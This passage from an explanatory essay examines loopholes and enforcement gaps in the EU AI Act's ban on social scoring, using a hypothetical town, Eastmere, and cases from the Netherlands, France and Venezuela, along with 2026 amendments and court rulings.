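Civil society groups want the ban to be firmer. When the Dutch data protection authority asked for comments on the ban, CAIDP Europe, which campaigns on AI policy, called for an unambiguous prohibition without loopholes. It cited the Dutch childcare scandal, Rotterdam's welfare algorithms and the scoring system of France's family benefits agency.

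These cases show why loopholes matter, but also why a simple ban is hard to write. All three concerned public benefits, and a state has good reason to check that benefits go to the right people. If the law lets it use scores for this, there must be some test of which data and penalties are acceptable. Without scores, officials have to rely on their own judgment to choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too.

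The ban's vagueness matters least in extreme cases. A court should have little trouble ruling against a city that takes away benefits over late library books, and where there is doubt, the scorer should bear the burden of proof. The vagueness matters more for welfare and credit scores, because their designers can give a plausible reason for almost every item they include.

### Scores that a captured government could still use

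The test of context is useful because it makes bundling harder. If Eastmere used AI to combine parking fines with attendance at the governing party's rallies and gave market stalls to people with high scores, the council would have to explain what rallies have to do with running a stall. The mayor's sincere belief that rallies build community spirit would not matter, because the ban depends on how the score affects people.

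But relevant criteria can serve a ruling party too. Suppose its supporters have mostly lived in the town for decades, while newcomers vote for its rivals. A housing score that heavily weighted length of residence would favour the party's voters, even though the data would clearly relate to housing. A court could still find the weight unjustified, but the council would have a reasonable argument for it. Tirole would ask whether the government stands to gain from a criterion, but the ban does not directly include that test.

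The council could avoid the ban more easily by not using AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as the program that adds up Eastmere's points. It would also exclude the Venezuelan program that showed who had signed a petition, and a scheme like Rongcheng's if its program only applied a fixed table. Genicot acknowledges that many scores do not use AI. The GDPR covers automated decisions of this kind, but a government can authorise them by passing a law that includes safeguards. A fixed list of points may suit a captured government better, since it is cheap to run and everyone can see what the government wants from them.

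A government that offers only rewards may still breach the ban. The Commission notes that giving some people priority for housing or a job programme means treating others less favourably, so the ban may cover such rewards. But the Commission allows a shopping site to offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, since everyone else can still use the normal process. Eastmere's half-price bus pass resembles the refunds, because residents without it can still take the bus.

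**Ratings of companies.** The ban protects people and groups of people, so in principle it doesn't cover scores given to companies. A score like Zhejiang's would mostly fall outside the ban even if the province used AI. The Commission makes an exception, applying the ban to a company score that combines ratings of individuals, such as all the employees, and directly affects them. If a well-connected firm won a contract and a competitor's workers lost their jobs as a result, the effect on those workers would probably be too indirect to count.

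A national parliament cannot make a banned score lawful by voting for it, because national law must comply with EU law, as the Commission points out. A general score for good citizenship would therefore remain banned. A law with a narrower purpose would be harder to challenge in court. For example, a governing party could authorise a score to detect children at risk, list parents' "contact with extremist groups" among the relevant data, and then decide which groups were extremist. Judges would have to look beyond the law's stated purpose to see the problem.

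Security agencies and the police have more freedom. The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. The Commission also lets police combine data on people's social behaviour from several contexts, if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the resulting treatment of those people is proportionate. These powers have legitimate uses, but a government that wanted to rate its opponents would have an incentive to call them a security threat.

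### Who enforces the ban

Each country chooses the authorities that enforce the ban. These authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, which for companies can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a government that captures a score may also be able to influence the authority meant to stop it. Under the Act's rules on penalties, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each country also decides how far public bodies can be fined. A government could therefore exempt its own agencies from fines, although the ban would still bind them.

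An order to switch the system off would do more than a fine in these cases. Residents can also go to court, as opponents of the Dutch SyRI system did, and the Commission can take a country to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. Both routes are slow enough that a government could use the score in at least one election before a final judgment.

The national authorities could act from 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 none had announced any action over social scoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban may have deterred the worst systems, or few may have existed in the first place. But the lack of cases is poor evidence that governments were obeying the ban, because the authorities were barely ready to act. Every country should have named its supervisors and a single point of contact by August 2025, yet Marcelin reports that the Commission's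 list still had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the ban on social scoring, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked. The amendments added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend the existing bans.

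The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules also cover systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, and they require such things as good data and human oversight. Until they apply, people subject to a welfare score that is flawed but not bad enough to be banned have to rely on older laws on privacy and discrimination.

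Courts have meanwhile strengthened some of the older protections. The Dutch finance ministry sent a letter refusing compensation to someone who had been in the tax authority's register of suspected fraud. The Dutch Council of State held that the letter was a decision a court could review. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about how their scores are produced. But they have to ask for it, so the right does little for people who, like the Dutch parents, do not know they have a score.
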